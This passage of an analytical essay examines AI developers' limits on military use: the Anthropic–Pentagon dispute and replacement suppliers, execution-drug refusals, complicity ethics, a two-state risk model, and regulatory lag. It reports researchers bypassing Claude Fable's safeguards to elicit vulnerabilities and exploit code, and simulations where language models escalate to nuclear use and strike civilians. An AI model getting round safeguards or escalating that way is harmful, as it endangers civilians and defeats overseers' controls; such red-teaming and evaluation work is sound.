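OpenAI signed its contract on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It says its three red lines rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The published contract language is narrower. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Department can change much of that policy itself. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today,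 so later changes would not loosen it.

On 2 March OpenAI and the Department added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sources. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, OpenAI added the surveillance limits hastily after a backlash from the public and its own staff.

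Google followed on 27 April, and its terms seem looser. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, whereas Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google says it still believes nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". In February, however, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. A firm can evidently refuse to build a weapon and still sell the military a general-purpose model on very broad terms, much like the interviewee in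 Bowne's thesis who would sell the Department cars but probably not tanks.

On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Not all eight are substitutes for Claude. Some mainly sell chips or cloud computing, and Reflection had not yet released a model to the public when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth about the agreements in July.

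In that letter, Warren (2026) complained that the Department had given Congress almost no details of the contracts, and asked for their full text. A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit revealed more. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, covering the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section on "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The released Google and xAI papers contain no such section. This is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

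One of the documents describes special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed contract and later said it was not the final version. OpenAI says the Department proposed the wording, the company rejected it, and the signed agreement does not contain it. The equivalent passage in the 27 February amendment is redacted, so outsiders cannot check.

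Anthropic refused only two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the objection depends on whether other companies allow them. If OpenAI and Google keep their models out of both, the Department has replaced Claude without obtaining from them what Anthropic withheld. If their limits don't apply to uses the Department judges lawful, it has found a complete substitute. The published terms are consistent with either possibility, and xAI has not publicly claimed the same limits.

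### Delay, and a worse substitute

Refusal can still delay a military use until the next supplier catches up. In February an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies "are just behind" in specialised government applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In March the head of a defence software contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, because it had used Claude to write many of the prompts and workflows. Some staff were deliberately delaying the change, and others had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel, as Air Force Times (2026) reported.

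The Department took about seven months to replace Claude. Emil Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Department had stopped using Claude by 5 October, some weeks later than planned, according to a BBC report summarised in Korean by 정 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

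The military kept using Claude during those seven months while it installed the replacements, reportedly including in the war with Iran. The delay that can be credited to Anthropic's limits came earlier. From late 2024 until February 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the classified networks, and it came with both bans, so for more than a year the Department had no permitted way to use such a model there for either purpose. The value of that delay depends on whether the Department would otherwise have tried either use, which nobody outside it knows.

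The next refusal will probably delay the Pentagon for less time. A sole supplier has a lot of leverage, but using it teaches the customer not to depend on one supplier again. In March, Michael told an interviewer that this dependence had been a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders (Fortune, 2026). By September he was calling it a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the Department now says it wants to prevent "AI vendor lock".

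A refusal can also leave the military with a worse model, which may reduce or increase the harm. In mass surveillance, a weaker model may do less harm because it will find fewer of the people being sought, although it may also flag more of the wrong people. In targeting, a weaker model could easily be more dangerous. Suppose analysts use a model to check 1,000 proposed targets and it wrongly approves 2 per cent of them, or 20. A substitute that wrongly approves 3 per cent would make 30 mistakes. It would make fewer than 20 only if analysts used it for fewer than 667 targets, and people would then have to check the rest and would make mistakes of their own.

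It is hard to say whether the actual substitutes were worse. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, which gave him a reason to favor its competitors, but the models had also improved since March.

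Changing models is risky even if the new one is just as good. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people come to over-rely on machines, told Scientific American that she worried about the early stages of the switch. Operators had learned by trial and error where Claude tends to go wrong, and might keep checking for its mistakes while the replacement made different ones. A developer that cares about civilians has to count this risk against refusing, at least when its model is already in use.

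### When drug makers refused to supply executions

Drug companies provide a longer record of what happens when suppliers refuse a government. Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, had planned to make the drug in Italy. It stopped producing it in January 2011, after Italy demanded a guarantee that none would be used in executions. Lundbeck, a Danish company, then stopped distributors from selling its pentobarbital to prisons that carry out executions. The European Union put export controls on such drugs that December. When Pfizer imposed its own restrictions in 2016, more than 20 companies had already imposed similar ones, and no approved manufacturer openly sold drugs for executions.

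Executions in the United States fell from 52 in 2009 to 20 in 2016 and 11 in 2021, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. The companies' refusals probably account for some of the fall, but these totals don't show how much. Executions had already fallen from 98 in 1999, before the refusals began. New death sentences had dropped from more than 300 a year in the mid-1990s to about 30 in 2016, and the pandemic held executions down in 2020 and 2021. Executions then rose again, to more than 45 in 2025, with Florida carrying out about two fifths of them.

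The effect of the established manufacturers' almost unanimous refusal to supply execution drugs is easier to see in individual states. South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and 2024. Its drugs expired in 2013, and for about a decade it could not buy more, until it passed a law that kept suppliers' names secret. Litigation over other execution methods also held it up. Texas turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and continued executions with almost no delay.

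The substitutes were sometimes worse for the prisoners. Several states turned to midazolam, a sedative that doctors do not normally use as the sole anaesthetic for surgery. In 2014 Arizona gave Joseph Wood 15 doses of midazolam and an opioid, and he took nearly two hours to die. Other states changed the method. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and in March 2025 South Carolina carried out the country's first execution by firing squad in 15 years.

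The analogy with military AI fails mainly because governments played a different role. *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace* (2015), by the law professors James Gibson and Corinna Barrett Lain, argues that European governments did more to cause the shortage of execution drugs than the industry's own ethics did. Governments wanted Hospira and Lundbeck to refuse, but Anthropic's own government opposed its refusal and punished the company for it. The drug companies also gave up very little money, because prisons buy tiny quantities, whereas each of the Pentagon's 2025 AI agreements was worth up to $200 million.

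AI developers have some advantages over drug companies that refuse to supply executions. A pharmacist can mix pentobarbital, but very few organisations can train a leading AI model, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a customer without recalling any stock. However, anyone can count executions and examine how they went, while the public has no comparable record of how the military uses a model, so developers may never find out whether refusing worked.

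### Whether a refusal that changes nothing can still be right

In the worst case for the developer, a rival immediately supplies an equally good model with no limits. Whether the developer should still refuse then depends on whether joining in a wrong is blameworthy even when it makes no difference. Kutz would say it is, as the previous section explained. Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions without relying on what the participants intend.

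Jonathan Glover's paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) imagines a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each has clearly done harm. Suppose instead that each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all still go hungry. Glover concludes that we should count tiny harms as fractions of the whole instead of treating them as zero.

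This is a good answer to an engineer who says that one more feature can't matter. It doesn't quite answer the objection that another company will supply the technology anyway. A bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans on the plates, but a developer's refusal prevents no harm if another company replaces it.

Derek Parfit considers a similar excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit replies that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

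Suppose only five developers could supply a model for a wrongful use, and all five are ready to. If all five had refused, the use would not have happened, so none of them can excuse itself by pointing to the other four. But this reply fails if the military could do the same thing with a model that anyone can download, or could train its own, because then no group of companies could have prevented the use by refusing. Palantir's battlefield assistant, which ran on a freely published model, suggests that this is already true for some tasks. Another limit is that both people fire in Parfit's example, while a developer deciding whether to refuse may be sure that the others will supply the model. Parfit did not think people must always do their part in a joint effort that they know will fail.

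Bernard Williams made a different argument, the argument from integrity, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that researches them. A colleague points out that if George declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with much more zeal. Williams thinks a theory that simply tells George to take the job leaves out that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, and that a person cannot be expected to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make it efficient.

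Anthropic made a similar claim in court, saying that dropping its two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It is doubtful that a company can have integrity in Williams's sense, since it can change its owners, managers and stated purpose. But its employees can, and many of them chose their employer partly for its limits. Glover was wary of appeals to integrity because they can put avoiding wrongdoing oneself above other people's lives. His worry applies here if the substitute is less careful. George's replacement would do more weapons research, and a developer's replacement might agree to switch off safeguards that the original developer would have kept.

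A refusal may also change what others do later, even if it has no immediate effect. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms three days after Anthropic's deadline, amid a backlash that would have been much smaller if Anthropic had quietly signed. OpenAI and Google now describe the two limits as shared across much of the industry. In April a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Axios that congressional offices had been in touch more often in recent weeks, though he thought Congress was still paying too little attention.

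Yet Google accepted looser terms than OpenAI two months after the dispute became public, which suggests the refusal did not set a firm norm. Turning to other suppliers can also send a signal to the company that refused. Warren quotes a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. So far the refusal seems to have changed what companies say about military use more than the terms they accept.

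### Refusing together

Developers might agree to refuse together so that the military can't turn to another company. If five companies decided independently and each refused with probability 0.8, the military would be left without a model with probability 0.33. If they made one joint decision with the same chance of refusal, that probability would rise to 0.8. Such a pact would be fragile, because a company that broke it would have the whole market to itself. It would also raise problems under competition law.

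In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors not to sell to a customer can be an illegal group boycott. A good cause is not necessarily a defence. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though the Court accepted that higher fees might have improved the defendants' representation. In 1978 it had rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, reasoning that Congress should decide whether competition in a particular trade is dangerous.

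AI developers could answer that they were asking only for limits on use, not for more money. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a politically motivated boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county, but those boycotters were mostly customers, not competing sellers. A court might be more lenient with a pact that brought its members no profit, but few company lawyers would want to take that risk, particularly when the customer is the government, which also prosecutes antitrust cases.

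Developers have safer options than a pact. Each can decide separately and publish its reasons, which is broadly what the drug companies did. Matching policies are legal as long as the companies have not agreed to adopt them. Publicly offering to refuse if the others do is riskier, since regulators may treat it as an invitation to collude. Developers can also lobby together for a law binding them all. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, gives companies a defence against competition claims when they act under a voluntary agreement, but the government has to sponsor the agreement.

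OpenAI instead asked the Department to offer the terms it had negotiated to every AI company, and said it would join a working group the Department planned for the leading developers and cloud providers. If every supplier had the same limits in its contract, the military could not escape them by changing supplier. But the Department would have to agree, and by July it had not told Congress whether the eight companies had signed the same terms.

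## The argument that states watch their adversaries and neglect global catastrophe

Even if every American supplier put the same limits in its contracts, the Department would have a reason to resist them, because China's and Russia's suppliers would not have signed. The second argument for developer-side limits starts from this rivalry. Governments in a military contest, it runs, are poor judges of dangers that threaten everybody, so somebody else has to take those dangers into account. It has four steps:

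1. Defence ministries judge military AI chiefly by the advantage it gives them over rivals.
2. Military AI adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every country, such as a war that escalates out of control or a system that its operators cannot stop.
3. A state that adopts military AI bears only part of this added risk, so it adopts more than is good for the world.
4. Somebody outside the contest should therefore set limits, and developers are able to.

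### Two states and a shared risk

Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to adopt some military use of AI. A state that adopts it gains 3 points and its rival loses 3, because strength is relative. Each adoption also adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in which every state would lose 200 points, which is an expected loss of 2 points per state. Adopting therefore brings a state a net gain of 1 point, whatever its rival does. The rival loses 3 points in strength and 2 in added risk, or 5 in total.

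| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Home state does not adopt** | Home 0, rival 0 | Home −5, rival +1 |
| **Home state adopts** | Home +1, rival −5 | Home −4, rival −4 |

Both states adopt, and each ends up with −4, though both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government has correctly counted its own expected losses from a catastrophe and left out only the losses it imposes on others.

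Suppose a developer in the home state refuses to supply AI for this use, nobody else can supply it, and the rival continues its own use. The total risk falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. But the home state drops from −4 to −5, because it loses 3 points of strength and saves only 2 in risk. The rival rises from −4 to +1, and a third country with no part in the contest rises from −4 to −2.

If ten such countries are looking on, they gain 20 points between them, the rival gains 5 and the home state loses 1. Somebody who cares equally about everyone would welcome this outcome. But a defence minister answers to the one country that loses, and can fairly ask why a company based there should impose that loss. Anyone making the argument has to address this conflict, which talk of "global" risk tends to hide.

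The conflict depends on how much risk each adoption adds. Adopting is in a state's own interest only if the gain exceeds the expected loss, which in this example requires each adoption to add less than 1.5 percentage points of risk. If the true figure is 2 points, mutual adoption leaves both states at −8, and the home state would get −7 if it alone refused. A government that wrongly believed the figure was 1 point would adopt anyway, and a developer that stopped it would leave the country better off. "Neglect" can therefore mean two different things. A state may understand the danger but disregard the share that falls on other countries, or it may underestimate the danger to itself. The developer's refusal serves its own country only in the second case.

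The rival might also give up the use in response to a refusal. If the probability of this is q, the home state's expected result from refusing is −5(1 − q), which is better than −4 when q is above 0.2. That could plausibly happen if the two governments negotiate and can inspect each other. It is much less likely if the rival has only heard about a company's refusal, particularly while the company's own government is openly looking for a replacement. If the replacement arrives, as it did for Claude in about seven months, both states are back at −4.

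The example also assumes that the risk depends only on how many states adopt. An unequal contest may be more dangerous than an equal one if the stronger side is tempted to attack or the weaker side thinks it must strike before it falls further behind. In that case, a one-sided refusal might not lower the total risk.

### What defence ministries are buying

There is good evidence that defence ministries value AI mainly for the edge it gives them. Hegseth put this most bluntly in his January memorandum, where he ranked the danger of moving slowly above the danger of imperfectly aligned models. In the terms of the example, he was claiming that the gain exceeds the expected loss. His estimate may be bad, but making it isn't quite the same as ignoring the risk.

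Defence contracts also suggest that states focus on their adversaries. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence programmes that use or probably use language models, and describes their purpose as "decision advantage". American doctrine has long taught that the side that observes, decides and acts faster than its opponent tends to win, and officials hope AI will speed up this cycle. One programme, Thunderforge, is meant to draft operations plans and orders and run automated wargames of the options. The Pentagon planned to install it first at the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, where the likely opponents are China and Russia. China has also made AI in military planning a national priority.

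Budgets are stronger evidence of a government's priorities than speeches. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two thirds. A Senate committee wants the same office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected against opponents who adapt. The government could have reasons other than neglect for the cut, but this office would find out how the new systems fail, and the Department is hurrying to install them.

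The idea that any delay helps the enemy is older than the current administration. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?*, written before language models were common in defence, describes start-ups and investors telling lawmakers that whatever slows military AI is a win for Russia and China. The essay's main reply is that nobody has shown that AI wins wars. An army might defeat an opponent's AI more cheaply by jamming its communications or using tactics missing from its training data. This reply in effect challenges the 3 points in the example, because if the true gain is below 2, each state would be better off without the technology even if its rival kept it. Militaries have since adopted AI far more widely, which shows they expect an advantage, but there is still little public proof that AI wins wars.

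### Language models in simulated crises

The second premise, that military AI adds to the risk of catastrophe, is much harder to test because nobody can rerun a real crisis with and without an AI model. Researchers have simulated crises instead.

In the best-known early experiment, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five language models play eight countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) recounts that all five escalated unpredictably and none had calmed the crisis by the end. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, was the most aggressive. Those models are now obsolete, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

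In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers. They did not appear less prone to escalation than older models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

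At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, which the simulation's random accidents escalated to all-out war. Opponents de-escalated in response to only a quarter of nuclear moves. No model made a concession in any of the 329 turns, even when it was losing badly.

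In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won three quarters of the time. A developer that had tested the model only in games without deadlines would have thought it safe.

The rules of the game explain some of this. Territory shifted towards whichever side escalated more, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Escalation also wore down both sides' forces, but there was no separate penalty for deaths or for harm to the rest of the world. Some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. The models were therefore playing to win in something close to the two-state example, with most of the catastrophe left out. The results are still informative, because premise 1 describes ministries that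 think in a similar way. But they are little evidence of what a model would advise if asked to weigh all the harms, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding statistically.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a far larger study, gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

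The 2 per cent and 95 per cent figures are compatible because the first is a share of single answers and the second is a share of whole games in which anybody used a nuclear weapon even once. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or some 31 decisions. If each decision independently carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. Repetition alone could therefore account for roughly half of the 95 per cent, and the incentives, the deadlines and the opponent's provocations would have to account for the rest. Repetition also matters outside the laboratory, because staff may consult a model many times during a long crisis.

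The benchmark's most worrying result for a military user may be the inconsistency of the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. But Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

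The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM, but did not raise it significantly for the other five models.

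The benchmark has no human answers to compare with, so nobody can tell from it whether the models are more reckless than the officials they would advise. Its multiple-choice format also distorts some results. Gemini and GLM declined to cooperate with arms control in around 70 per cent of answers, but when the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. Scale AI, whose staff helped to write the benchmark, also sells planning tools to the Pentagon, though it is unclear which way that would bias the results.

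Users can make models less aggressive quite easily. Elbaum and Panter, both at the Council on Foreign Relations, used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat part of the 2024 experiment, running each version of the game ten times. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76, or 57 per cent, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They therefore call restrictions on the use of language models in national security "premature".

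They are right that a careful ministry could do a lot without the developer's help. But they tested one small model in one scenario that began peacefully, and the crisis still worsened over the 14 days, though more slowly. Their remedy also leaves the wording of the prompt to the user. Staff who are losing a war may not think to ask for de-escalation, and Payne's results with deadlines suggest that pressure can undo restraint that looked solid beforehand.

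The models may also tolerate more civilian harm as a crisis goes on. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts, set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so the choice of supplier made a large difference. The models' score for tolerance of civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

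The experiments give decent support to a modest version of the second premise. They show that language models can push a crisis towards escalation, that their advice changes with details that should not matter, and that good behaviour in one test does not guarantee it in another. They do not provide a figure to replace the 1 per cent in the example. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which puts models in a repeated security dilemma much like that of the two states, treats such work as a complement to history and to experiments with people, which seems about right. The experiments also test models as players or advisers, and real officials can ignore a model's advice, though nobody knows whether they would under the pressure of a reported missile attack.

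### When governments do worry about catastrophe

The first premise is too strong if it means that states attend only to their rivals. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

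These are real signs of concern, but they require little sacrifice from their supporters. Generals are not eager to let AI launch missiles, so a state that rules it out gives up hardly any advantage. The Senate draft does not forbid using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, although a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, the Arms Control Association reports. Burnham's call commits nobody until other countries accept it. This fits the example rather well, because states are giving up uses when the gain is small and the danger to themselves is obvious, and hesitating when the gain is larger.

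The argument has more trouble explaining what happened in June 2026, when the American government acted against a danger from AI and the developer thought the government was overreacting. On 9 June, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

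On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

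Anthropic's account is the most detailed, though the company had an interest in playing down the danger. It says that weaker models, including some of its competitors', could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* likewise describes the capabilities in the Amazon report as nothing new. Anthropic still trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

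The quarrel over military use does not fully explain this episode. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, also restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request. A government that only wanted its companies to move faster would not have held back the newest products of two leading developers. The episode therefore counts against any claim that states cannot act on the wider dangers of AI, since it shows that they can act within three days and on evidence that the developer considers flimsy.

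Yet the order restricted only foreigners' use of Fable. An American criminal could have kept using it under the order's terms. It became a general shutdown only because checking users' nationality was difficult in practice. When the controls ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". The government had noticed a danger that could harm almost anyone and had treated it largely as a question of which country's citizens should have the tool. It was also inconsistent about adversaries, and evidently cared about money too. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that the office that stopped Fable had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China, in return for a cut of the proceeds.

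### Developers are in a race of their own

The fourth step of the argument requires someone outside the contest, and the June episode raises doubts about whether a developer qualifies. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic had recently filed to go public at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars and was racing to do so before OpenAI. It may well have been right that Fable was safe enough, but a company in that position has a strong incentive to believe so, much as a defence ministry has to believe that its new weapon is under control.

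The two-state example also applies to developers. A company that releases a powerful model takes customers from its competitors, while the added risk falls on everyone. Each company therefore releases more than it would if all of them could agree to wait. Something similar seems to have happened to the companies' own restrictions. Drinkall notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta all removed bans on military use from their policies as they sought defence work.

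Anthropic partly accepts the point. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, but complains that the June order did not follow such a process. A developer that wants the state to be able to overrule it on safety can hardly claim to be the neutral guardian of the world's interests.

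Developers gain little when a foreign army falls behind, so they have less reason than ministries to value military advantage for its own sake. But they still belong to a country. Anthropic's leaders openly want democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, and in June the company complied within hours with an order that treated its foreign customers and foreign staff as the problem. At best, a developer is less caught up in the military contest than a general, but it is still part of that contest.

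Anthropic's two limits are also only loosely related to the risk of global catastrophe. The ban on fully autonomous weapons helps somewhat, because a person who must approve each attack has a chance to stop an exchange that two sets of machines would have continued by themselves. The ban on mass domestic surveillance has a good aim, protecting Americans from their own government, but it has little to do with wartime escalation. Neither ban would stop officers from asking Claude whether to threaten a nuclear strike, the kind of advice that Payne and Jensen and colleagues were testing. Anthropic had also permitted offensive cyber operations, which could plausibly start or widen a war.

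A developer that took the argument seriously would set different limits. It might exclude the targeting of nuclear weapons, which the Senate draft leaves open. It might also refuse to let its models recommend military action in a crisis between nuclear powers until the models gave stable answers under pressure. Limits like these are easier than most to defend to the developer's own country, because a model that recommends a nuclear option one day and a conventional one the next, given identical facts, gives the country little advantage to lose. The country could lose much more by being the only one to forgo a swarm of autonomous drones that might decide a battle. For that, it needs an agreement with its rival, which no developer can sign.

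## The argument that regulation comes too late

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and still have no treaty on them. The third argument for developer-side limits is about what should happen in the meantime. It starts from regulatory lag, the time between a technology's use and the arrival of rules made for it, and has four premises:

1. AI models change faster than the law.
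2. Some harm done during the lag is irreversible.
3. The developer is the only party able to act in time.
4. The developer can lift an interim limit when the law arrives.

The argument leaves the final decision to lawmakers, so it should appeal to people who dislike the idea of companies making military policy. For the same reason, it gives little support to a developer whose lawmakers have already decided.

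### Where the rules stand

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. Their latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The United States and Russia gradually weakened the text, and in the early hours of the last day Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument will be binding. Løvold clearly wants a treaty, but the adopted wording supports this pessimistic account.

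The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The EU therefore left the subject to international talks like those that have just stalled in Geneva.

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive was meant to make these weapons less likely to fail and attack the wrong target. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never been clearly defined, and requires senior officials to review new autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need", according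 to Breaking Defense (2023). A revision in January 2023 added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers.

The directive is changing again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive never had a fixed revision cycle before.

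Congress may put some of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its June draft of the annual defence authorization bill, which sets policy for the Pentagon. Besides the nuclear-launch ban, the draft would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way for people to stop them, and fail-safe manual control. The military would have to keep records of how each system selects targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. The Department would also have to share details of its safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, point out that this would effectively override any attempt to rewrite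 the directive to remove people from lethal decisions.

The House passed a less detailed version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Like the Senate draft, it covers autonomous weapons, but it mostly directs the Pentagon to update its own policy. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's bill a week before the House vote to protest the war in Iran. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

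### The size of the gap

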